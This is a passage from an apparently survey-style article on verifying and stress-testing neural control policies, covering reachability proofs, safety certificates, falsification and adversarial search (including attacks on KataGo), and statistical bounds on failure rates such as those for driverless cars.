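In the example, a state x can move to 0.5 or above in one step only if 0.5x + u ≥ 0.5. If x always lies between −10 and 10, intervals allow u to be as high as 4, so x must be at least −7. On the remaining range u is at most 2.8, which raises the lower limit on x to −4.6. Further rounds raise it to −2.68, −1.14, 0.08 and 1.07. After six rounds in total, no starting state in [−1, 1] remains. By symmetry none can reach −0.5 either, so even plain intervals prove the requirement. With more rounds the limit approaches the exact value, 5.

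Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, apply this kind of repeated tightening to nonlinear systems, using better bounds than intervals. Their method, FaBRIC, runs forward analysis for most of the time steps and backward analysis for the last few, and proves safety if the two resulting sets don't overlap. In a benchmark with a simplified aircraft, the tightening made the backward set about 200 times smaller.

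Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) use another backward method in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. For each starting state, the method computes the smallest safety margin the system would reach under the worst possible disturbances. The system can fail from any state where that margin is zero or below. Lin and colleagues prefer this to pushing shapes forward, which they consider too conservative. However, the equations are usually solved on a grid over the state variables, and with 100 grid points per variable, six variables would need a trillion points.

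#### When the analysis is inconclusive

An over-approximation can prove safety but not failure, because the system may never reach the unsafe states it contains. In the example, plain intervals allow a value of 0.9 when the true maximum is 0.1. Xie and Alanwar's software therefore returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN, and UNKNOWN may mean that the system is unsafe or only that the enclosures were too loose.

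Their tests show that whether a proof succeeds depends heavily on the method. One system was an oscillator whose damping weakens as it swings further out. With Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate near a single point, the enclosure blew up at step 17 of 100 and the result was UNKNOWN. With Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole range, the same software proved the same requirement from the same starting set. Interval arithmetic proved none of the six cases in the comparison, although 50,000 simulated trajectories suggested all six were safe.

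To prove a failure, an evaluator needs either a concrete run that fails or an under-approximation, which is a set that contains only states certain to end up in the unsafe set. For this reason, alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample. It reports a property as verified or falsified, or as unknown if time runs out first. An evaluator should count an unknown region as neither safe nor unsafe, but such regions are good places to look for failures.

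### Certificates that hold for all time

Reachability analysis covers a limited number of steps. A certificate is a function of the state that guarantees safety or stability indefinitely if it satisfies a condition at every state in a region. The analyst checks the condition once for the region, so no error builds up from step to step.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the state the system should settle in, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

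V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

In the example, V(x) = x² works, because its next value is 0.01x², and κ can be as high as 0.99. All starting states therefore converge to zero. A barrier function h is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. In continuous time, h must never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it can approach, so it never crosses.

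Even loose bounds can be enough to prove that a system stays within a range indefinitely. Plain intervals, the crudest calculation in the example, could not show that the state drops below 0.5 in one step, but they did show that every state in [−1, 1] moves to a state in [−0.9, 0.9]. Since that range lies inside the original one, a system that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it.

Finding a suitable function is the hard part. A common approach is to train a second network as the candidate, have a verifier check it, and add any counterexamples to the training data. Li and colleagues favour training directly on the verifier's bounds, so that the policy and the certificate become easier to verify together. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting model took a fifth of the time to verify.

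An independent evaluator usually receives a finished policy and cannot retrain it, so they can only look for a certificate that fits. If they find none, the policy may still be safe. Lin and colleagues add that one kind of barrier function, whose stricter condition allows for errors in the estimated state, may not exist if the bound on those errors is too large.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

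Akinwande and colleagues tested FaBRIC on three systems, each with a small, a medium and a large network. Each range in the table runs from the fastest to the slowest of the three. "Avoid" means proving that the system never enters the unsafe set, and "reach" means proving that it gets to its goal. Forward analysis alone proves both in one run.

| System | State variables | Network | Time covered | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, reach |
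|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated cart | 4 | 3 layers of 50 to 200 units | 2 s | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 10–17 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 1 layer of 250 to 1,000 units | 10 s | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3 layers of 32 to 128 units | 1 s | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

For the car, FaBRIC proved both properties in less than half the time of forward analysis. For the cart, the backward calculation took more time than it saved. For the aircraft, FaBRIC was faster at proving that the aircraft avoids the unsafe set but slower overall, and the longest run took almost three hours to cover one second of motion. Network size made surprisingly little difference for the aircraft, where forward analysis took 6,980 seconds with layers of 32 units and 7,223 seconds with layers of 128.

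The starting sets are also tiny compared with an operating envelope. The car starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide, within an area of 24 by 24 units. Covering the area would take 230,400 such squares. At about 260 seconds each, proving that the car avoids the unsafe set would take nearly two years on the same machine, for just one narrow band of headings and speeds. Larger squares might also work, and many machines could share the job. Even so, a successful benchmark result proves safety over much less than a declared envelope. Akinwande and colleagues note that methods that propagate shapes through the system typically handle more state variables than FaBRIC's kind of analysis, but less precisely.

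Two annual competitions track the tools. One of them, ARCH-COMP, which its organisers describe as a friendly competition, has a category for closed loops with neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools and 12 benchmarks. The field of closed-loop tools is still small, and the 2026 edition applied four (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) to 12 benchmarks.

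VNN-COMP tests tools that verify neural networks in isolation, an open-loop task. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon. The organisers run every tool on standard hardware, with settings chosen by its developers, so the comparison of speed and scale is fairer than one based on each team's own figures. But a high score doesn't show that a tool can follow a physical system through fifty time steps without its enclosures growing too large to be useful.

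### Policies out of reach, and the case for small networks

Policies that act on camera images are the clearest example of what these methods cannot yet cover. An open-loop tool can sometimes prove that a network's output stays correct under every small change to one image. But the images a camera could take of a runway, in every light and from every position, are not all small changes to one image, and nobody has an exact formula for them.

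Lin and colleagues verify a controller without modelling the camera images it depends on. In one of their case studies, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while a network uses camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline and its heading. They assume that the errors in these estimates stay within a fixed limit, and verify the controller against every error up to that limit. The approach is sound if the limit is large enough to cover the errors on every image the aircraft will see, but the evaluator still has to rely on testing to show that it is.

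General-purpose robot policies are even further from being proved safe. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes these policies capable also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. Household robots add another problem because a closed-loop proof needs a model of everything the robot might touch and of the people around it.

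Defenders of proof can reply that regulators are unlikely to start with policies like these. The networks most likely to be certified for safety-critical control are small, with a few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The VerticalCAS policy that the DLR researchers studied has five inputs, and researchers have already exhaustively analysed networks for a related collision avoidance system, ACAS Xu.

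This is a good argument about the network, but a small network can control a complicated machine. The ADMIRE fighter has twelve state variables, and the clearance exercise varied five more quantities that stay constant during a run. A proof covering all of them would involve 17 variables, nearly three times as many as the largest FaBRIC benchmark. Engineers can often leave some out, such as the aircraft's compass heading when they analyse a pull-up, but they have to justify each omission.

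A proof can also be useful without covering the whole envelope. Evans and Armellin analysed a network with five layers of 32 units that steers a spacecraft to a rendezvous. The starting positions covered an area of 110 by 300 metres, and the starting velocity was fixed. Their program divided the area into 35 regions and found acceptable bounds in 30 of them, which made up 92.2% of the area. The other five lay towards one edge. An operator could declare only the acceptable part as the operating envelope and direct further tests at the rest. A strict guarantee would require a proven limit on the error of the method's polynomials, which the method only estimates by extrapolating from their coefficients.

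## The case for searching for failures

Evans and Armellin's program left five regions unproven, and there may be no proof at all for a policy that acts on camera images. Without a proof, an evaluator can only test, and supporters of search argue that evaluators should test where failure is most likely. In their view, evaluators have reason to trust a policy when they have tried hard to make it fail and could not. Flight control specialists in the GARTEUR group took a similar position when they favoured a worst-case optimiser.

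### Falsification and the most likely failure

Besides the operating point, a search can vary the disturbances, which are what the environment does to the system during a run, such as a gust of wind or another driver braking. A run at operating point x with disturbance sequence w has a safety margin ρ(x, w), and it fails if the margin is below zero. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, which looks for any failing combination of x and w, from most-likely-failure search, which looks for the most probable one, given a model of how often each disturbance occurs.

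Neither search needs the system's equations or the network's weights, only a simulator that returns a result. An evaluator can therefore apply them to networks far too large for a proof. The number of possible runs makes searching difficult. For the ADMIRE fighter, specifying one gust value every tenth of a second for ten seconds would add 100 numbers to the seven that define the operating point.

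Plain falsification can also return failures that no policy could prevent, such as a collision with a car that swerves across the road at the last moment. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) argues that evaluators should look for likely accidents, since no driving policy can avoid every possible one.

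### Turning a requirement into a margin

A search that learns only whether each run passed has nothing to guide it until it happens on a failure. With a margin, it can start from the runs that passed most narrowly. Engineers often write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", because a few fixed rules then give the margin:

- A condition on one quantity at one moment, such as "the angle of attack is at most 29°", has the margin 29° minus the angle.
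- "Not" reverses the sign of a margin.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin during the run, and "eventually" takes the largest.

The fighter's margin is the "always" rule applied to that first condition.

For collision avoidance, Corso, Moss and colleagues give the requirement that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. At any moment it is enough for one of the two distances to be large, so the rules give

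ρ = min over time of max(horizontal distance − 500, vertical distance − 100).

Suppose a run has three moments that matter. The last column compares the parts of the margin after dividing each by its own limit, 500 or 100 feet.

| Moment | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Margin in feet | Scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 ft | 50 ft | 1,500 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 600 ft | 80 ft | 100 | 0.2 |
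| 3 | 300 ft | 130 ft | 30 | 0.3 |

The run passes on either scale, but the moment when it came closest to failing depends on the scale. Minimising the margin in feet means trying to close the vertical gap at moment 3, while minimising the scaled margin means trying to close the horizontal gap at moment 2. The choice of units can therefore determine which failures a search finds. Corso, Moss and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate the margin, and that the margin can change abruptly, which makes it hard to minimise.

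### Three families of search

Global optimisers treat a whole run as one long list of numbers. Simulated annealing alters the list at random and keeps any change that lowers the margin. If a change raises the margin by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ), so a larger β makes this less likely. Accepting some bad changes helps it escape a local minimum, where every small change raises the margin even though a lower margin exists elsewhere. Evolutionary algorithms, such as the genetic algorithm that Menon and colleagues used on ADMIRE, combine and mutate the best lists found so far. These methods need only the final margin, but the space they search grows exponentially with the length of the run.

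Tree search builds runs step by step. It stores the states it reaches, then returns to one and tries a different disturbance from there, so many runs share the same beginning. This saves a lot of simulation, but the simulator must be able to restart from a stored state and repeat a run exactly.

Reinforcement learning trains a second policy to observe the state of the simulation and choose the next disturbance. This approach works with random simulators and long runs because it doesn't have to represent the full sequence of disturbances. Training can take many runs, and according to Corso, Moss and colleagues it is sometimes brittle.

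### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a form of most-likely-failure search. At each step, the searcher chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. The run ends if the system fails, and the searcher loses λ points if the run ends without a failure. In a failing run, the rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one.

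The disturbance model that Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer used for driving illustrates this. In each 0.18-second step, another car drives normally with probability 0.976, accelerates moderately with probability 0.01 and accelerates hard with probability 0.001. Braking and changes to its turn signal or intended direction account for the rest. Suppose the policy's car crashes if the other car accelerates hard once or moderately three times in a run of ten steps.

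| Disturbances | Outcome | Log-probability | Total if λ = 5 | Total if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | −0.24 | −5.24 | −100.24 |
| One hard acceleration | Crash | −7.13 | −7.13 | −7.13 |
| Three moderate accelerations | Crash | −13.99 | −13.99 | −13.99 |

With the penalty λ at 100, the searcher does best by making the other car accelerate hard once, which is about 950 times as likely as three moderate accelerations. With λ at 5, it does best by leaving the other car alone, so it would report no failure even though two exist. The penalty has to outweigh the improbability of any failure the evaluator wants to find. A fixed penalty is also the same for a near miss as for a wide one, so an evaluator may prefer a penalty that grows with the distance between the cars.

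The ranking depends on the disturbance model. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no real driving data for theirs and chose the probabilities by hand. If hard accelerations were ten thousand times rarer than they assumed, the three moderate accelerations would be the more likely cause of a crash.

They also object that adaptive stress testing doesn't necessarily explore the range of ways a system can fail. Their own method samples from all failures in proportion to their probability. It first computes v(s), the probability that a run from state s will end in failure, by working backwards from the failure states. It then chooses each disturbance w with probability

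p(w | s) × v(next s) ÷ v(s).

When these probabilities are multiplied along a run, every v cancels except the first and the last. The last is 1 because the run ends in failure, so the method samples each failing run with probability exactly equal to its share of all failures. The tests used a rule-based car turning left at a T-junction, with one other car and then with four. In both scenarios, the method found more failures than random simulation and two other sampling methods. In one collision, the other car sped up after the turning car had predicted enough time to cross.

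### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

When a test returns only a pass or a fail and failures are rare, a search has no margin to guide it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed learning from earlier versions of the same policy, which fail more often. They tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling and on a car in a racing simulator, training five agents for each task.

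The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after about 300,000 episodes of training. An evaluator who ran another 300,000 episodes from random starting poses would still have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls. Most evaluations are much shorter and would usually have found no falls, making the agent look perfectly reliable.

During training, the researchers recorded each episode's starting condition and outcome, along with how far training had progressed. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a starting condition. To find a failure in the finished agent, they drew a batch of starting conditions from the test distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new batch until the agent failed. Every failure they found therefore came from a condition that could also arise in normal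 testing.

With the predictor, finding a fall took an average of 33 episodes for the median humanoid agent, instead of 110,000. When the reduction in episodes was calculated separately for each of the five agents, the median was 3,100-fold. In the driving task, the reduction was 198-fold. The reduction in time was smaller because the predictor took 70 minutes to train. Including training, finding a fall took a little over an hour instead of 77 hours.

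The predictor works if some starting conditions are hard for weak and strong agents alike. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h(agent), where g measures the difficulty of the starting condition x and h the weakness of the agent. A version of the agent that falls once in 100 episodes provides 1,100 times as many failures per episode for learning g as one that falls once in 110,000. The predictor may badly misjudge h for the finished agent, but this doesn't affect the ranking of starting conditions, which is all the search uses.

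Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor will direct tests to the wrong places if the finished agent fails in entirely new ways. A simpler search they tried, which reran every starting condition that had caused a failure in training, shows how this can happen. It found no failures in one humanoid agent because the agent had learned to handle those cases without becoming safe in general. The matching failure regions in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* do give some support, for simple control tasks, to the assumption that failures in training resemble later ones. An outside evaluator may also be unable to use the method, since it needs training records that developers don't always share.

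### Beating superhuman Go programs

The best-known case of a search finding failures in a policy with excellent average performance comes from Go, although a board game has no continuous operating envelope. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent entirely on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights. As in the humanoid search, training moved from weaker versions to stronger ones. The researchers also gradually increased the number of positions that KataGo examined before each move.

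Their search first produced an opponent that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and searched again. The new opponent led KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from exploiting a specific weakness. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

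KataGo learned by playing against itself. Cyclic groups rarely arise in such games, according to a commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, so KataGo had few chances to learn how to handle them. Its strength in ordinary positions did not reveal this gap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training, which its developer had already done. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and retraining the program. The third was building a program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had met in training, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

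| Program under attack | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" (KataGo needlessly gives up two stones) | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

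The defences did make attacks harder. The cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the figures do not describe the current KataGo.

KataGo has since lost a match to a human who used no such attack. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, so the result doesn't show that humans have caught up in even games.

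A Go opponent can deliberately steer the game towards a policy's weakness. A failure that only such an opponent could bring about may matter little for an aircraft, because gusts of wind occur without regard to the policy's weaknesses. An evaluator would also need to know how probable a failure is.

### Searching for different kinds of failure

The same commenter suggests that each attacker finds one or two of KataGo's flaws more or less by chance and then concentrates on exploiting them, leaving many others undiscovered. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) describes a similar problem with image classifiers, where a search that follows one promising direction keeps finding nearly the same failure. Its method limits the number of tests for each possible wrong answer and moves on when it reaches that limit, even if it is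 still finding failures.

Quality-diversity search looks for varied failures by keeping the worst case found so far in each of many categories. It therefore keeps a new kind of failure even if it has already found a more severe one of another kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) applies this approach to policies that interact with other agents. Its method, MADRID, needs no training and works with any policy architecture, whereas each attack on KataGo required the researchers to train an opponent.

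Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, searched for failures in networks with continuous outputs, which turn camera images into electrical pulses for visual prostheses, devices that stimulate the retina or the brain's visual cortex. Safety limits on the pulses, such as a maximum charge (duration multiplied by amplitude), provide ready-made margins. The search shifts, rotates, brightens or otherwise alters ordinary images, and keeps an altered image for further changes only if it increases a measure of how much the tests have explored.

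The team compared eleven ways of guiding the search. Two that tracked the range of outputs and violations found the most unsafe pulses and the most varied ones, in networks for both the retina and the cortex. Device firmware normally blocks such pulses, but this also keeps developers from seeing the network's faults. The task is simpler than testing a closed loop, since each image produces one output and the search doesn't have to follow consequences over time.

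### What an unsuccessful search shows

Critics of search object that finding no failure proves nothing, because the searcher may have been too weak or looked in the wrong place. The Go experiments support them. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against a program that had been through nine rounds of retraining. When the program examined 4,096 positions per move, the attacker's win rate levelled off at 4% after 1,401 days of GPU time. An evaluator with only that result might have called the program almost secure. But the attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games against the same program, even when the program examined sixteen times as many positions. Three earlier versions of the program had also looked more robust than they were, because the attackers trained against them got stuck in local minima.

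An unsuccessful search can still be evidence without being a proof. How much it counts for depends on the search's power, meaning its chance of finding a failure if one exists. If the evaluator's prior probability that the policy has a failure is q, and the power is d, then after a search that finds nothing the probability is

q(1 − d) ÷ [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)].

If the probability that a policy has a failure is 50% before a search, a search that finds nothing lowers it only to about 40% when the search's power, its chance of finding a failure if one exists, is 32%. A power of 86% lowers the probability to 12%, and a power of 98% lowers it to 2%. A report that a search found nothing therefore needs an estimate of the search's power, which an evaluator can get only by trying the search on known failures.

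#### Planting faults

An evaluator can get known failures by planting them, much as Stefani and colleagues suggest doing to check a set of tests. The evaluator could make copies of the policy that each take a dangerous action in one small, randomly chosen part of the envelope, then run the search on every copy. If the search found all 20 of 20 planted faults, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of faults of that kind.

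This figure is of little use unless the planted faults resemble real ones. An artificial fault with sharp edges may be harder to find than a natural failure, because the margin doesn't shrink gradually around it. A fault modelled on known failures may be too easy to find. Earlier versions of the policy provide more natural examples, if the evaluator has enough compute to locate their failures by brute force. Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million random episodes of the humanoid to check their estimates of failure rates.

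#### Repeating and varying the search

Repeating a search from different random starting points can quickly raise the chance of finding a failure. Menon and colleagues' genetic algorithm found the exact worst case for the ADMIRE fighter in 8 of 25 attempts. If that case had been the only one to violate the limit, one attempt would have had a 32% chance of finding it, and ten attempts about 98%. But this calculation assumes that every attempt has a fair chance of success. If the algorithm almost never reaches some kind of failure, more attempts won't help much, and the evaluator needs a different algorithm, margin or starting point.

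#### Knowing when to stop

A search also needs a stopping rule. Corso, Moss and colleagues describe rules based on a low enough estimate of the failure probability, and others based on how well the tests fill the space of disturbances, measured by dispersion or discrepancy. For long runs, measuring how much of the state space the search has visited can be more practical. But the system may be able to reach only a small part of that space, so the score may never come close to 100%. The search can instead stop when additional tests barely increase the score, though a search trapped in one part of the space also stops making progress, as the attacker did when it levelled off at 4%.

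#### Guarantees of eventual success

Some searches are certain to succeed eventually, under conditions that an evaluator can check. Reserving a share of the tests for points drawn uniformly at random from the envelope is a simple way to guarantee this. If a tenth of the tests are random, the search has at least a 95% chance of hitting the ball-shaped failure region in the five-parameter grid after about 193,000 tests, however badly the guided tests perform. A ball half as wide has 1/32 of the volume and would take about 6.2 million tests for the same chance. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend running random tests alongside guided ones when estimating failure rates, which at most doubles the amount of testing needed compared with random testing alone.

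Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer's method gives a much stronger guarantee. If the exact value of v is zero at the starting state, this proves that no sequence of disturbances in the model can cause a failure. The proof requires the next state to depend only on the current state and the disturbance, with no other randomness, and the discrete states to be few enough to compute v for all of them.

Real positions and speeds are continuous, so the researchers represented each with 15 values, which gave 900 states per car. A computer can handle the 810,000 joint states of two cars. However, a zero in this table doesn't rule out a failure between the chosen values. Five cars have about 590 trillion joint states. For that scenario the researchers trained a neural network to estimate v, so a value near zero could be an estimation error.

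## The case for bounding the probability of failure

A search can show that a policy fails without showing how often it will fail in service. Because nobody can check a continuous envelope point by point, supporters of a statistical approach think evaluators should instead put an upper bound on the failure rate, such as one failure per million flight hours.

### The zero-failure bound

The failure rate depends on the operational profile. Let π(x) be that profile, written as a probability distribution over operating points, and let f(x) be 1 if the policy fails at x and 0 if it passes. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure probability of a run as

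p = ∫ f(x) π(x) dx,

which is the share of service that falls inside the failure region. An ODD, in their account, is a profile without the probabilities.

An evaluator who draws test conditions at random from the profile can bound p without knowing where the failure region is. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

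p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. A policy with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n runs. So n passes without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n. Three hundred passes support a limit of 1%, and three million support one in a million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If 100,000 runs drawn from the profile all pass, the bound is 3 in 100,000 whether the envelope has five parameters or fifty. A grid with ten levels for each of fifty parameters would need 10⁵⁰ tests. But the evaluator learns nothing from the bound about where the remaining failures are. The bound also assumes that the policy stays the same throughout and that the evaluator recognises every failure.

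### One failure in a billion hours

The bound is practical for modest targets but not for the strictest ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the failure rates permitted for key aircraft components and at each safety integrity level (SIL), an international grading from 1 for low-risk parts to 4 for high-risk ones. The last column applies the zero-failure bound to show how many years one copy would have to run day and night without failure.

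| Requirement | Highest permitted failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4, part used occasionally | 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
| SIL 1, part in continuous use | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 4, part in continuous use | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| Key aircraft component | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

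Engineers knew of this problem long before neural policies. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. More than half the time, a test that stopped at that failure would accept a system with ten times the permitted failure probability. Waiting for three failures would reduce that risk to about 1% but take 342 years.

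*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini still consider the target reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

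Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can restore confidence. This is a serious difficulty for neural networks because retraining can change a policy's behaviour anywhere in the envelope.

Simulation can speed up testing. Ten thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in about four months. But the resulting bound applies to the simulated system. As Zhao and colleagues explain, more runs reduce the sampling error but not the simulator's bias. Checking that bias against reality is hard when failures are rare, because a small real sample will usually contain no failures.

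### What driverless fleets have recorded

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before developers sold them.

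By September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had recorded 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*), almost the 275 million in RAND's calculation. Distance alone doesn't answer RAND's question, because the 275 million miles must include no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but software updates and new surroundings can change that rate.

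Injury-causing crashes are common enough to estimate their rate directly. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury-causing crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 15%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

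Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the comparison is fair. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to interpret for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. An empty robotaxi has nobody on board to injure, while a human-driven car always has a driver, so empty trips may account for part of the reduction in injuries. Waymo also accumulated most of the miles in the comparison after its cars had entered service, so those miles could not have justified the original decision to launch.

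### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, most tests drawn from the profile pass and reveal little. Importance sampling draws tests from a different distribution, q(x), which favours dangerous conditions, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose one flight in 10,000 meets a severe crosswind, and the policy fails in 10% of those flights and in no others. The true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, and a tester drawing from the profile needs five million runs to see about 50 failures. If half the tests have a severe crosswind, 1,000 runs give about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 1 in 100,000.

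The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions) as long as the tester's distribution q(x) is above zero at every failure that can occur in service. If half of the policy's failures in service occur in icing and q(x) excludes icing, the estimate will settle at half the true value, however many runs the tester adds.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) saw nearly this result in an experiment described in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. A controller had to keep a pendulum close to vertical despite random pushes, and it failed if the pendulum fell to the left or the right. One standard method learned to sample falls in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average. Its estimates varied little over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, so repeating the test would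 not have exposed the error. The researchers' own method, which chose each push according to the pendulum's current state, found falls in both directions and underestimated the probability by 4% on average.

A distribution can satisfy the condition and still give some failure so little probability that no realistic number of runs will include it. Drawing a tenth of the tests from the profile itself limits this problem by keeping every weight at or below 10, so the method needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain random testing for the same precision.

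Long runs cause another problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. Over 200 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of about 190 million, and a ratio of 0.9 gives a weight of less than one billionth. A few runs can therefore dominate the estimate.

Much of the research is about finding a good q. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor could provide one. For driving tests, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to make the surrounding cars create dangerous situations, in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They removed uneventful moments from the training data because these make up most of driving and the network learns little from them.

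Another method, subset simulation, finds the safety margin that only the worst 10% of runs fall below, generates more runs like those, finds the margin that 10% of the new runs fall below, and continues until the margin reaches zero. A one-in-a-million failure takes six stages, since 0.1⁶ is one in a million. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) cites a 2018 study that applied subset simulation to lane changes. The method works best when the margin shrinks gradually as runs approach failure.

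### Predicting results at untested points

A surrogate model predicts the results of runs that nobody has carried out. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the safety margin as an unknown function and assumes that nearby operating points have similar margins. For an untested point x it gives a predicted margin μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), so that

probability of failure at x = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)),

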